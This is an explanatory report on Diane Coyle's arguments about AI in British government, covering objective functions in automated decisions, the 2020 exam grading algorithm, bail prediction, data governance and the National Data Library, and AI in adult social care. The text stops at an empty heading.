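# Diane Coyle on AI in government and state capacity

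## Who Diane Coyle is and what the argument is about

Diane Coyle is a British economist and the Bennett Professor of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge. Her research covers productivity, economic measurement and the digital economy, and since the late 2010s it has also covered governments' use of software to make some of their decisions. According to her Bennett School of Public Policy profile, *Professor Diane Coyle*, one question motivates all of this work: "what does it mean for the economy to improve, and who benefits?" For government, the question becomes when AI improves a public service, and for whom.

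### Career and posts

Coyle studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, took a doctorate in economics at Harvard in 1985 and then spent a year as an economist at the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry. She then worked as a journalist, including eight years as economics editor of *The Independent*. Her CV on the Bennett School of Public Policy website lists a series of public appointments from 2001. She served on the Competition Commission, which investigated mergers and markets, until 2009, on the Migration Advisory Committee from 2007 to 2012, and on the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body, from 2006 to 2015, the last four years as vice-chair. By the time she wrote about automated decisions, she had spent years on bodies that make or shape public decisions.

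Coyle moved to Cambridge in 2018 after four years as a professor at Manchester. Cambridge founded the Bennett Institute for Public Policy, a research centre, that same year, and she went on to co-direct it. The Bennett School of Public Policy opened in October 2025 with money from the Peter Bennett Foundation and has housed the Institute since. Coyle is the School's Research Director and also directs a new master's course in digital policy for mid-career officials and analysts, which her CV dates to 2026.

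Coyle holds two advisory roles in British government, according to the UK government's *Industrial Strategy Advisory Council (ISAC) register of interests 2026* (2026). Coyle sits on that council, an independent committee of experts that advises ministers on industrial strategy and monitors its progress, and is an academic adviser to the Competition and Markets Authority, the regulator that took over the Competition Commission's work. Neither role carries responsibility for how departments use AI. Some official biographies still mention the New Towns Taskforce, but the CV dates that role to 2024–25. Coyle is also President-Elect of the Royal Economic Society, the learned society for British economists, and takes over as president for 2027–28, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Dame Diane Coyle appointed President-Elect of The Royal Economic Society* (2026). The CV also lists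 membership of an academic advisory group at Google for 2025–26 and a research grant from Meta in 2022, which are relevant because part of the argument concerns technology suppliers.

### Three terms and a benefit claim

**State capacity** is a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do, including the skills, data and organisation this takes. For example, Parliament can create a means-tested benefit, which depends on the claimant's income and savings, but paying the right people the right sum on time takes state capacity. The government needs income records that match the claimant, staff who know the rules, a computer system that can handle claimants whose working hours change every week, and an appeals office that replies to claimants.

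The phrase "state capacity" is common in political science, and this report uses it as a label for the theme. Coyle did not coin it, and it appears in none of the titles on her CV. The closest is the "incoherent state", from her work with the political scientists David Richards, Sam Warner and Martin Smith on how the Treasury controls public spending. When Coyle writes about AI in public services, she uses the plainer words "data", "know-how" and "accountability".

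**Machine learning** is software that finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict or decide, instead of following rules written by hand. In an older benefits system, a programmer writes a rule, such as refusing a claim if savings exceed the limit. A machine learning system starts from many thousands of past claims and their outcomes. It finds the combinations of features that went with, say, an overpayment, and uses them to score each new claim.

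The score does not settle what to do with the claim. For that the system needs an **objective function**, the precise, numerical statement of what it is to maximise or minimise. Suppose the score *p* is the probability that a claim is wrong, and the department has to choose which claims to hold back for a manual check. It might tell the system to keep this total as low as possible:

cost = *a* × (wrong claims paid) + *b* × (rightful claims held up)

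The average harm from paying a claim with score *p* is *a* × *p*, and the average harm from holding it is *b* × (1 − *p*). The system therefore holds a claim whenever *p* is greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*). If the department counts the two mistakes as equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If it thinks that leaving an entitled family without money is four times as bad as paying out wrongly, the cut-off rises to 80%, and many people who would have waited get paid at once. The data and the software are the same in both cases, and only the weights differ. Somebody has to choose those two numbers before the programmer can set the cut-off, even if a minister has left the balance between error and hardship vague in a speech.

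### The main texts

Coyle was lecturing on AI and welfare economics, the branch of economics that asks whether a change leaves people better off, by 2017. The texts that matter most for government are these:

- June 2020: in "'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges", an article in *Science*, Coyle and the machine learning researcher Adrian Weller argue that asking for explanations of automated decisions exposes unsettled questions of policy.
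- 2020: in an essay for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, Coyle takes the same difficulty to a policy readership and sets the exactness that software needs against the vagueness on which political compromise often rests.
- October 2021: *Cogs and Monsters*, a book about the state of economics, ties AI to the discipline's own habits, since engineers build machines to optimise in much the way that textbooks assume people do.
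- Spring 2022: "Socializing Data", in the journal *Daedalus*, makes the case that data about one person is useful only in comparison with data about others, so that its value is collective.
- March 2025: Coyle, in *AI can unlock productivity in public services*, an opinion piece for the University of Cambridge, sets out what the public sector would have to change before AI pays off.
- June 2025: the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Just outcomes* (2025), a joint report with the Web Science Institute at Southampton, summarises four workshops from 2024 on AI for the public good, which the Nuffield Foundation funded.

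On the podcast The New Bazaar (2024), Coyle described the "cogs" of the 2021 title as individuals who make sensible choices "given their objective function" and ignore one another and social norms. This is the standard simplified person of economic theory. It is also a fair description of an optimising program, which is why an economist had something to say about machine learning.

Unlike the other texts, *Just outcomes* records what workshop participants from several disciplines and professions said about administrative justice, place, public health and market failure, and the research questions they raised. Coyle helped to run the workshops, but the observations in it are not necessarily her own views. Her Bennett colleagues also publish under their own names, including Jeni Tennison, whose policy brief on public sector data Coyle cites with approval in the March 2025 piece.

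Coyle's most direct statement on government since the summer of 2025 is *The people's AI?* (2025), a blog post reviewing the economist Maximilian Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction*. In it Coyle repeats that AI exists to optimise some objective function, citing *Cogs and Monsters* and "some recent as-yet-unpublished lectures". These are very probably the Wittgenstein Lectures, which Coyle gave over five days in June 2025 at the University of Bayreuth in Germany, since the CV lists no other lecture series that year. Coyle had already used their title, "Automating the Economic Style of Reasoning", for a 2023 review of a book by the sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman on how economists' ways of thinking spread through American policymaking.

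According to the abstract in the University of Bayreuth's *Wittgenstein Lectures 2025* (2025), economic reasoning has shaped modern societies for more than half a century, and the results now include environmental crisis, inequality and stagnation. The abstract adds that public bodies are now adopting machine learning, which automates that reasoning. The second lecture was announced with the question "can social welfare truly be coded?" Coyle turned next to data, arguing that the choice of what to measure affects an algorithm's decisions as much as its programming does, and then to power and accountability inside organisations. The last day, announced as "The Public Option", made the case for stronger public infrastructure to discipline digital markets. A public option here is a publicly owned or non-profit service that competes with commercial ones.

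Coyle is most candid about her uncertainty in the blog post. On the hopeful view, using AI for public decisions will expose hidden assumptions and biases and so force people to argue about them openly. On the gloomy view, the assumptions will become harder to see, partly because people commonly believe that the computer must be right. Coyle wrote that "things could go either way", and that her view depended on her mood. She added that every official and politician should have to read Kasy's book "as they chirrup about using AI in public services".

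### The British setting

Public service productivity, the amount of service the state gets from a given quantity of staff, equipment and purchases, has been roughly flat in Britain for nearly two decades. Satisfaction with digital government services fell from 79% to 68% over about ten years, according to the UK government's *A blueprint for modern digital government* (2025). Ministers in Keir Starmer's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, hoped AI would help with both.

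Two plans came out in January 2025. On the 13th the UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* response (2025). The plan was a set of recommendations that the government had commissioned from the technology investor Matt Clifford. Much of the response concerns the wider economy, including a twentyfold expansion of publicly controlled computing power by 2030 and zones where data centres get easier planning approval and power supply. For public services, ministers accepted an approach called "Scan, Pilot, Scale", under which departments look for promising uses of AI, try them on a small scale and spread the ones that work. They also promised a National Data Library to open up public sector data to researchers and innovators.

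The blueprint followed on 21 January. It set up an enlarged Government Digital Service as the "digital centre of government" and laid out six priorities:

1. join up services across organisations;
2. use AI for the public good, with a new unit to build AI tools and put them into services;
3. extend shared digital and data infrastructure, such as a single login;
4. put digital leaders into senior posts and invest in skills;
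5. reform funding and procurement;
6. publish more data on performance.

The blueprint's diagnosis is perhaps more telling than its remedies. People needed more than 44 different accounts to deal with government, and a parent whose child qualified for free school meals might have to apply for up to 15 services. Only half of public services were digital. The blueprint lists five root causes (leadership, structure, measurement, talent and funding), and a lack of clever software is not one of them. The government's own account of its difficulties was therefore already close to Coyle's, even if speeches about AI suggested otherwise.

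Coyle's March 2025 piece was in part a response to these plans, and opens with a remark about "sluggish technology" by Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Coyle agrees about the sluggishness and sees "tremendous potential" in AI, but finds it hard to tell hype from realistic opportunity. She cites a council that claims its adult social care staff saved 44% of their administrative time with AI and could start on a backlog of people needing help. The council's figure comes from one of many pilots, and the time saved improves care only if managers put it to that use. Coyle's reservation is that spreading such a result across the public sector would take better data, more staff who understand AI, and rules about who is responsible for a decision.

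Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had held both AI policy and digital government. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of Whitehall, took over AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. The Government Digital Service went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Kanishka Narayan became minister for AI, a post split between the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. In October Downing Street was still looking for an AI adviser whose brief would include public services, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a Guardian story.

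Ministers justify the move by urgency, arguing that a department at the centre can press the others to act. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, thinks it is a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, she points out that the Government Digital Service struggled to change other departments when it sat in the Cabinet Office. The new minister for AI also does not directly control that service, which now includes the government's own team of AI developers. It is too early to know whether Dunlop is right about the results. But the reorganisation has put the people who set the strategy for public sector AI in a different department from many of those who can build it, which is more a question of state capacity than of technology.

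Coyle argues that AI can improve public services by saving time and money and by raising their quality. It will not do so by default, because the same tools can hide a poor decision as easily as they can expose one. The outcome depends on the capability of the state that uses them.

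## Why automating a public decision forces a government to state its aims

Many public policies are compromises between people who want different things, and they often hold because nobody wrote down the ultimate aim. A machine learning system cannot rank claimants or applicants until it has an objective function, so somebody has to choose among the aims that politicians left unsettled. Coyle and Weller made this argument in *'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges* (2020), and Coyle developed it the same year in an essay for Brookings, *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*.

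Both texts start from **explainability**, which is how far the reasons for a system's output can be put in terms a person understands. By 2020 it was a common principle in AI ethics, often discussed as a technical problem of seeing inside a "black box". Coyle and Weller thought some of the hardest difficulties concerned the accountability of the organisations that use the software, rather than the technology.

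In the essay, Coyle gives two reasons why explaining a model is not enough. One is that larger models usually perform better but are harder to understand, so a government that wants accuracy has to give up some clarity. This trade-off may matter less in social policy. In *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making* (2020), a Bennett Institute post written in a personal capacity, Annabel Manley cites an exercise in which 160 teams of scientists tried to predict how children's lives would turn out. Their best models were only marginally better than a formula with four variables. Where the difference is that small, a department can use the simple formula and explain it, with little loss of accuracy.

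Coyle's other reason would still apply however much the tools improved, because explaining a model cannot supply an aim that the policy never had. Coyle (2022), in *Socializing Data*, calls such policies **incompletely theorised agreements**, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for agreements on what to do among people who disagree on why. These agreements leave the ultimate aim unstated. For example, two people can accept the same sentencing guidelines even if one wants prison to punish offenders and the other wants it to reform them. Public housing policy has swung between favouring families in most need and favouring those likely to pay the rent, and many of the same families would get a home either way. The disagreement only matters for families who would get a home under one criterion but not the other. Officials can decide those cases one at a time, but automating the allocation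 requires the government to settle them all in advance.

### A loan scheme in numbers

Coyle's own illustration is emergency lending to businesses during the pandemic. Ministers can agree that a firm qualifies if it was trading before the crisis and has lost a third of its sales, without deciding whether the scheme exists to save jobs or to get the money back. Suppose that three firms qualify, that each wants the same sum, and that a system has to rank them. All the figures here are invented. The system might use this score, where *w* is the weight on jobs, between 0 and 1:

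score = *w* × (jobs saved / 40) + (1 − *w*) × (chance of repayment)

| Invented firm | Jobs saved | Chance of repayment | Score at *w* = 0.1 | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant group | 40 | 40% | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Parts manufacturer | 30 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Software consultancy | 8 | 90% | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.34 |

The consultancy ranks first when *w* is below about 0.21, the manufacturer from there to about 0.58, and the restaurant group above that. The order reverses completely between the first and last columns of scores, even though no fact about the firms has changed.

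Coyle mentions weighting the two aims equally as one option, but this isn't neutral, because the result depends on the units. The formula divides jobs by 40, the largest number among these three firms. If a programmer divides by 80 instead, perhaps because a bigger firm has applied elsewhere in the country, then at *w* = 0.5 the restaurant group drops from 0.70 to 0.45 and the consultancy only from 0.55 to 0.50. If there is money for two loans, the second now goes to the consultancy.

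The restaurant group would learn from an explanation of the model that it scored too low because its chance of repayment was poor. That would be true, but the group could still ask why repayment counted for as much as jobs, and only whoever chose *w* could answer.

Coyle's claim that automating such a decision requires an objective is a little too strong. A programmer could code the agreed criteria as ordinary rules, and nobody would have to choose *w* as long as there was enough money for every firm that qualified. Her argument applies to systems that rank, predict or optimise.

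### The exam grades of 2020

Coyle's main case is the grading of school exams in England in 2020. The government had cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to award grades. Teachers submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject and ranked their pupils. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. For each school and subject, the model predicted a spread of grades from the school's past results, adjusted for how well the 2020 pupils had done in earlier exams compared with previous years' pupils. The exam boards then assigned the grades in that spread in the order of the teachers' rankings. If the predicted spread for a large class included no A*, the top-ranked pupil would not get one, whatever grade the teacher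 had submitted.

Two design choices made this worse for strong pupils at weak schools. Ofqual (2020) had decided in May that the model would ignore any recent improvement or decline in a school's results, because it thought reflecting trends risked unfairness. Where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, including those from past years, the model gave more weight to teachers' grades, which tended to be generous. Coyle overstates this slightly when she writes that the algorithm omitted small classes, but she is right that the rule helped private schools, where small classes are common.

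For A levels, the exams that decide most university places, the process lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades and raised 2.26%, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). Most moved by a single grade, and 3.5% fell by two or more. After several days of protest, the government abandoned the results. Pupils kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The share of A-level grades at A or A* was then 13 percentage points higher than in earlier years, according to *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* (2020). The government had replaced its aim of keeping standards stable with a different one.

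Ministers had publicly stated the aim of preventing grade inflation beforehand, although Coyle says they had not. Williamson (2020), writing as education secretary on 31 March, told Ofqual in *Direction under s 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act* to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years, as far as possible. The government published the direction on 3 April. Ofqual then consulted on the aims of the model, and 89% of respondents agreed with them. However, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that the regulators in all four UK nations held back the full method until results day.

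So the case supports Coyle's argument, but not in the way she tells it. The aim was public, and hardly anyone objected until they could see what it did to particular pupils. Ofqual also had a fairness argument, since without standardisation a pupil with a generous teacher would get a higher grade than an equally good pupil with a strict one. Fairness between schools conflicted with fairness to the individual, and no statement of aims in the spring had made that clear.

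Coyle adds that the algorithm increased educational inequality, though nobody intended it to. The Office for Statistics Regulation reports that, on the regulators' own analyses, attainment gaps between groups did not widen. It thinks the perception that poorer pupils had lost out was a main cause of the anger. Group averages can hide unfair results for individuals, such as the best pupil a struggling school has had in years, but since the gaps did not widen, the strongest complaint concerned those individuals rather than whole groups.

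### Bail

Coyle's second case is bail in American courts, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail until trial. She writes that, according to one model, letting an algorithm make bail decisions would cut the prison population by 40% without increasing reoffending. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) reports a matching figure but makes a narrower claim.

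The researchers trained a model to predict what a defendant would do if released. Comparing it with judges is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. The researchers partly solved this by relying on the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They could take the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later conduct they knew, and check which of them the model would have jailed to reach the strict judges' rate. In one simulation, using the model cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or cut the share in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

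That second number refers to people awaiting trial, who by Coyle's estimate make up roughly a third of the prison population, so the total would shrink by something like 14%. She also warns that the algorithm might deny bail to a higher proportion of people from minorities. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. They simulated the effects rather than testing them in working courts, but their finding suggests that two aims that seem bound to conflict sometimes don't, and that the way to find out is to state both aims and measure the results against them.

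The study also supports Coyle's main point. It notes that judges may care about more than the outcome the model predicts, for instance about violent crime or racial inequity, and that anyone using such a tool has to specify what counts as a good result. British police have had to make a similar choice. Manley describes a tool from Durham Constabulary and the University of Cambridge that treats releasing someone who then reoffends violently as a worse error than holding someone who would not have reoffended. The resulting model makes the cautious error about twice as often as the dangerous one. Manley considers it good practice to set and justify such weights openly, even when they are equal.

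### Complexity and surprise

A government that has settled its aims still has to decide which decisions to automate. In "Socializing Data", Coyle distinguishes complexity from uncertainty, which people often confuse. Complexity means many interacting variables, in which software can find patterns that no official could. Under uncertainty, conditions change in ways nobody expected, and people have the advantage because the statistical relationships in the old data stop holding. Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour in response.

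On this view, a model could spot fraudulent claims well in an ordinary year but badly in the first months of a pandemic, when millions of people with unfamiliar work histories apply at once. Coyle expects more such shocks and concludes that wider automation needs more human judgement alongside it.

The first half of this is well supported. Besides the bail simulation, Ashesh Rambachan estimates in a later study of New York City judges that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The second half rests more on theory than on tests, and the exam case is mixed evidence for it. The conditions of 2020 were highly unexpected, and human judgement replaced the algorithm. But the teachers' grades averaged about half a grade above those of earlier years, according to Ofqual's *An evaluation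 of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*. Whether people did better than the model depends on which of the two aims one holds, so even this comparison requires a stated objective.

### Is it better to say it aloud?

Some scholars see having to state aims openly as a benefit of automation. A government can tell the system to minimise reoffending subject to a rule, such as granting bail to equal proportions of each group, and the system may still do better than human judges. This also puts the objective in writing, which judges don't do when they weigh considerations privately. The bail results support this position.

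Someone still has to choose the rule, and Manley points out that fairness has several mathematical definitions, many of which cannot hold at the same time. Two groups can have similar overall error rates while one has more wrongful detentions and the other more wrongful releases.

Coyle's reply is mainly political. She concedes in the Brookings essay that openness about objectives might eventually be healthy for democracies, but thinks it would be uncomfortable, since "compromises work by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions". In a 2021 column, *The Dangers of Data-Based Certainty*, she wrote that democracies often use "constructive ambiguity" to reconcile interests, for example over whether the police and courts should err towards jailing the innocent or freeing the guilty. The difficulty does not arise when both sides want the same thing, as when a bank and its customers want to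 stop fraud, or a doctor and a patient want the right diagnosis. It is most acute in policing, justice and welfare, where many people do not believe that the state has their interests at heart. Coyle thinks it naïve to expect a published objective to settle anything in these areas, and wants governments to restore trust in the institutions first.

This argument is persuasive about how legislation gets passed. It is weaker for people who lose by the compromise, because they cannot contest a trade-off that nobody has admitted making. Coyle also offers no test for telling useful ambiguity from evasion, or for knowing when an institution has become trustworthy enough to automate its decisions.

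In her October 2025 review of Kasy's *The Means of Prediction*, Coyle hopes that governments' aims will be exposed, whereas in 2020 she had treated such exposure mostly as a problem for compromise. Kasy argues that the conflicts over AI are between people who disagree about which objectives it should optimise, and that those affected by algorithmic decisions should have a say in them. He restates the case in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026). The labour economist David Autor, in a 2026 review of *The Means of Prediction*, calls this framing "almost self-evidently correct". Coyle finds the case for democratic control powerful, and notes that policy choices always had winners and losers and often involved predictions, long before AI.

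### Instructions in ordinary prose

Coyle and Weller were writing about systems built for one task with one numerical target. A department can now give a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, a written instruction such as "favour firms that will protect jobs and are likely to repay". Nobody has to enter a value for *w*, so politicians seem able to leave their aims vague again.

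It probably does not last beyond the first batch of applications, though this is an inference from Coyle's argument, not something she or Weller tested. The model still has to put one firm first. If it picks the restaurant group from the invented example, it acts as if *w* were above 0.58, and if it picks the consultancy, below 0.21. The developer's training has shaped that weight, and the department that wrote the instruction may never see it. The ranking might also shift when an official rewords the instruction or the supplier updates the model, in which case there is no stable weight to find. The model's own explanation is not a reliable check, since it can be fluent without matching whatever produced the ranking.

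Human officials have also always settled vague instructions out of sight. But a few hundred caseworkers will settle them in different ways, whereas a single model may settle them the same way in every case. A model is also much easier to test than an official. A department could run thousands of made-up applications through it, varying only the jobs or the odds of repayment, and estimate how much weight each carries in its decisions. Ministers would then face the choice they had avoided. So the argument seems to survive in a weaker form. A language model does not force a government to state its aims in advance, and someone has to test it to find out which aims its decisions serve.

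In 2022, Coyle considered a related way to avoid stating aims, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what to optimise from what people already do. It can cope with an uncertain objective, but it assumes that the status quo is what people want. A system that learned housing policy from past allocations would keep the old balance between need and rent, even where councillors had meant to change it.

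### Checks, records and the law

Coyle expects accountability to rest mostly on checking results afterwards, because the workings of a complex model are hard to interpret. She adds in the Brookings essay that governments do surprisingly little systematic monitoring of policy outcomes, despite plenty of guidance on how to do it. Vague aims are presumably part of the reason, since nobody can judge whether the loan scheme worked without first stating whether its aim was jobs or repayment.

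Checking in advance might have caught problems in the exam case. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that the regulators tested the grades mainly in aggregate, with little human review of individual results before release, and left odd cases to the appeals process. It judged that concern over pupils whose grades fell far below their teachers' predictions was predictable. It also recommended clearly dividing responsibility between whoever commissions a model, typically a minister, and the officials who build it. This division matters for Coyle's argument because choosing the weights is the commissioner's job, but it easily falls to the programmer.

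Britain's main transparency measure is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for publishing what an algorithmic tool does, why a public body uses it, what data it draws on and how people oversee it. The government introduced it in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than statute. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Departments were slow to comply, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. Each record states the tool's purpose, which makes some progress on Coyle's problem. But a purpose such as "to identify high-risk claims" is much less precise than an objective function, and a department can complete the template without saying how many rightful claims it would delay to stop one wrongful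 payment.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the law on automated decisions from February 2026. Previously, an organisation could make a significant, fully automated decision about someone only if a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. The Act allows such decisions more generally and keeps tight limits mainly on those that rely on sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

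These safeguards apply when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, so whether they apply depends on whether an official who approves a score has really considered the case. If software refuses someone a benefit, they can ask for a person to review the decision. The Act does not expressly require the department to disclose how it weighed wrongful refusals against wrongful payments.

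## What a public body needs before AI improves a service

A department that knows what it wants from an AI system may still fail to improve the service. In the March 2025 piece, Coyle names three conditions: usable and linked data, staff who know how to use AI, and rules that let those staff act on its output. Suppose a council buys a tool to predict which older residents will fall at home. If the hospital's records of past falls never reach the council, the tool will miss people. Even with the records, a social worker who doesn't know how often the tool is wrong may trust it too much or ignore it. And a social worker who interprets the prediction correctly still can't prevent the fall if a manager takes two months to approve a handrail.

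### Data for a purpose

Preparing data is slow because someone has to put records into a consistent format, link them across organisations and keep them secure. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes better use of data, tested more than 13,500 web pages and then told MPs that government data was not ready for AI.

In "Socializing Data", Coyle explains why the difficulty is political as well as technical. Data is **relational**, meaning that its value comes from comparing people. The police can't identify a face in a camera image until they compare it with a database of other faces. The council's tool can't use one woman's medical history to predict a fall until it has compared that history with those of thousands of people who did or did not fall.

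Private ownership is a poor fit for such data. Many people can use the same data without using it up, and one person's decision to share it affects others, who may gain useful information or lose privacy. An owner has little reason to consider those effects. Ownership also tends to end up with large companies. Coyle's example is John Deere, which has argued in American copyright proceedings that farmers who buy its tractors only license the software inside and have no right to repair the machines. Some economists propose paying people for their data, but that would still treat each record as a separate piece of property.

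Coyle also thinks the privacy debate focuses too much on individual consent. She says less about why consent fails, but the same logic applies. If most patients share their records, a tool can make a reasonable guess about those who refused, and if one group refuses more often, the tool will work worse for that group.

She would instead grant rights to use data for limited, specific purposes, modelled on the way people behave offline. For example, a student's address should not affect how their exam is marked, even if the address is no secret. Under such a rule, the council could use hospital records to prevent falls but not to investigate someone's savings. A small qualitative study suggests the public may think this way. In focus groups and interviews for Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026), participants wanted to know who could see which data and for what purposes.

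Coyle's main example is the pandemic. Phone apps could record which phones had been near each other, but almost every government adopted a system from Google and Apple that kept this information from officials. Coyle argues that the lockdowns that followed restricted people's freedom more than would have been necessary with effective contact tracing. A right to use the data only for tracing might have avoided this. But she doesn't estimate the effect better tracing would have had on lockdowns, and privacy was not the only obstacle. Britain first built an app that sent contact data to a central system, and dropped it in June 2020 partly because it detected iPhones poorly. Coyle is more convincing when she argues that governments could have done more about unequal health outcomes if they had linked data on people's health, jobs, ethnicity and housing.

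A public body does not need to link all its data. Dominic Cummings, who became the prime minister's chief adviser in 2019, promoted "seeing rooms" where screens of live data would help leaders run the country. Coyle thinks such a room cannot give a complete view of society. Every dataset depends on categories that somebody chose, and those categories change how people behave. For decades, for instance, governments have guided policy by GDP, which leaves out housework and nature. Much useful knowledge, such as a carer's sense that a client has stopped coping, also never enters a database.

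### What became of the National Data Library

The National Data Library that ministers promised in January 2025 is so far a catalogue, though it could have become a place where public bodies link records for agreed purposes. The government launched it in June 2026 by relaunching data.gov.uk, its open data website, according to Wray's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*. Lanman and Panayotova (2026) explain in *The National Data Library* that it links to data that public bodies publish rather than holding it centrally. Their team cut the share of broken links from over 30% to about 7%.

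By October the Library had over 80 new pages gathering data on common topics and listed more than 46,000 other datasets, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Research* (2026). When an MP asked how long people wait for access, the minister replied that most of the data needs no approval, and that the government does not track discussions where a publisher has to grant a licence.

This routine work is useful, but it doesn't help a council that needs personal records to predict falls. Coyle had asked for clear regulations and common standards across the public sector, but the National Data Library (2026) roadmap puts compulsory standards and tools for exchanging data outside the scope of current work. Ian Murray, the digital minister at the launch, called his approach to other departments "more carrot than stick" in an interview for O'Malley's *We finally (sort of) know what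 the National Data Library is*. O'Malley thinks the lack of enforcement power may be the biggest missed opportunity, because the early Government Digital Service changed Whitehall largely through its power to block other departments' digital spending.

The work on personal data is happening elsewhere. A pilot in Hammersmith, Leeds and Liverpool aims to connect health, education and childcare records so that fewer young children miss out on support. In September 2026, *Connecting data to enable modern digital government* (Durkee, Gaydhani and Richards, 2026) still described the pilot as exploring how to make those connections. A progress update from January, *National Data Library* (2026), listed five more projects, including one on planning adult social care. These small projects are closer than the Library to what Coyle proposed because each has a defined purpose.

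### Staff who can use a prediction, and may act on it

Coyle writes that public services have some people with deep expertise in AI but too few with a broader understanding of how to use it. The master's course she directs, the MPhil in Digital Policy, is partly her response to this shortage. The course may improve how departments plan their use of AI, but it won't train the social workers who are given lists of predicted falls.

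That social worker needs to be able to work out how many of the people the tool flags are likely to fall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 older residents will fall this year, and the tool correctly flags 80 of them. It also wrongly flags 20% of the other 900, which is 180 people. The list then has 260 people on it, of whom only 80, or 31%, will fall. Someone who has heard that the tool "catches 80% of falls" could easily think that 80% of the people on the list will fall, and spend the budget on that basis. False alarms also use up time and goodwill. *Productivity and Responsible AI in Adult Social Care* (Hoskins and van Ark, 2025) cites a study in which clinicians working with a system for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, said they would trust it more if it raised fewer false alarms.

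In a 2024 survey, 71% of 415 public administration managers named a lack of skills as an obstacle to using more AI. Hoskins (2025), who cites the survey in *An Old Challenge in the New Era*, argues that organisations provide too little training because they lose part of the return if newly trained staff leave for other employers. A central body can correct this by paying for courses.

Coyle writes that the benefits depend on a third condition, that employees feel able to make informed decisions. Her short article does not say which rules should change, but those on blame are an obvious place to start. If a social worker overrides the tool and the resident falls, she is held responsible, whereas if she follows it and it is wrong, she can blame the tool. It is therefore safest for her to agree with it every time, which means the council loses the benefit of her judgement.

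Hoskins thinks public bodies need reviews that separate honest experiments and ordinary errors from recklessness, so that staff report problems early. Aviation does this well, but airlines lose money and customers when planes crash, whereas a benefits agency might meet its savings target by refusing valid claims. The agency therefore needs penalties for harm as well as protection for staff who admit mistakes. In social care, even the basic guidance is unfinished. Lacey (2026), in *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, describes work to inform that guidance, which the health department was still funding that summer.

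### What the social care evidence measures

Coyle's only numerical example of a benefit is a council's claim to have saved 44% of administrative time. She does not name the council, give a source or say who measured the saving and how, so readers cannot check it. The saving also applies only to administrative time. If a social worker spends half the week on administration, a 44% cut frees 22% of the week, or less if the council did not count the time spent correcting the AI's drafts.

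Similar tools have spread quickly. One that records and summarises conversations was in use at 85 councils by early 2025, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, interviewed 39 social workers and managers, and many of the social workers reported meaningfully less paperwork. But most councils' own evaluations focused on time saved or cases handled, so it is unclear whether anyone received better care.

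Coyle said in 2025 that she and Bart van Ark, who runs the Productivity Institute in Manchester, had studied AI in adult social care and would publish soon. This appears to be the study that Hoskins and van Ark published in September 2025. Both work at the Productivity Institute and thank Coyle for comments, so the findings are theirs rather than hers or the Bennett Institute's.

They find limited evidence that AI is raising productivity in the sector. One review they cite, of AI in nursing care, found that 83% of studies relied on data from laboratory conditions. They also show how a tool can save money but make care worse. Scheduling software that minimises travel time may send a different carer every day, and visits then take longer because the carer doesn't know the client.

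Official statistics may not show a real improvement. The Office for National Statistics estimates that productivity in care for older adults fell by nearly 16% between 2010/11 and 2022/23, but its preferred measure leaves out care in people's own homes, for which it lacks activity data. A council that used AI to arrange home care for everyone on its waiting list would barely affect the figure. A better test would be to give the tool to a randomly chosen half of a council's teams, then compare how long people wait and how they are doing six months later.

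### Two savings estimates

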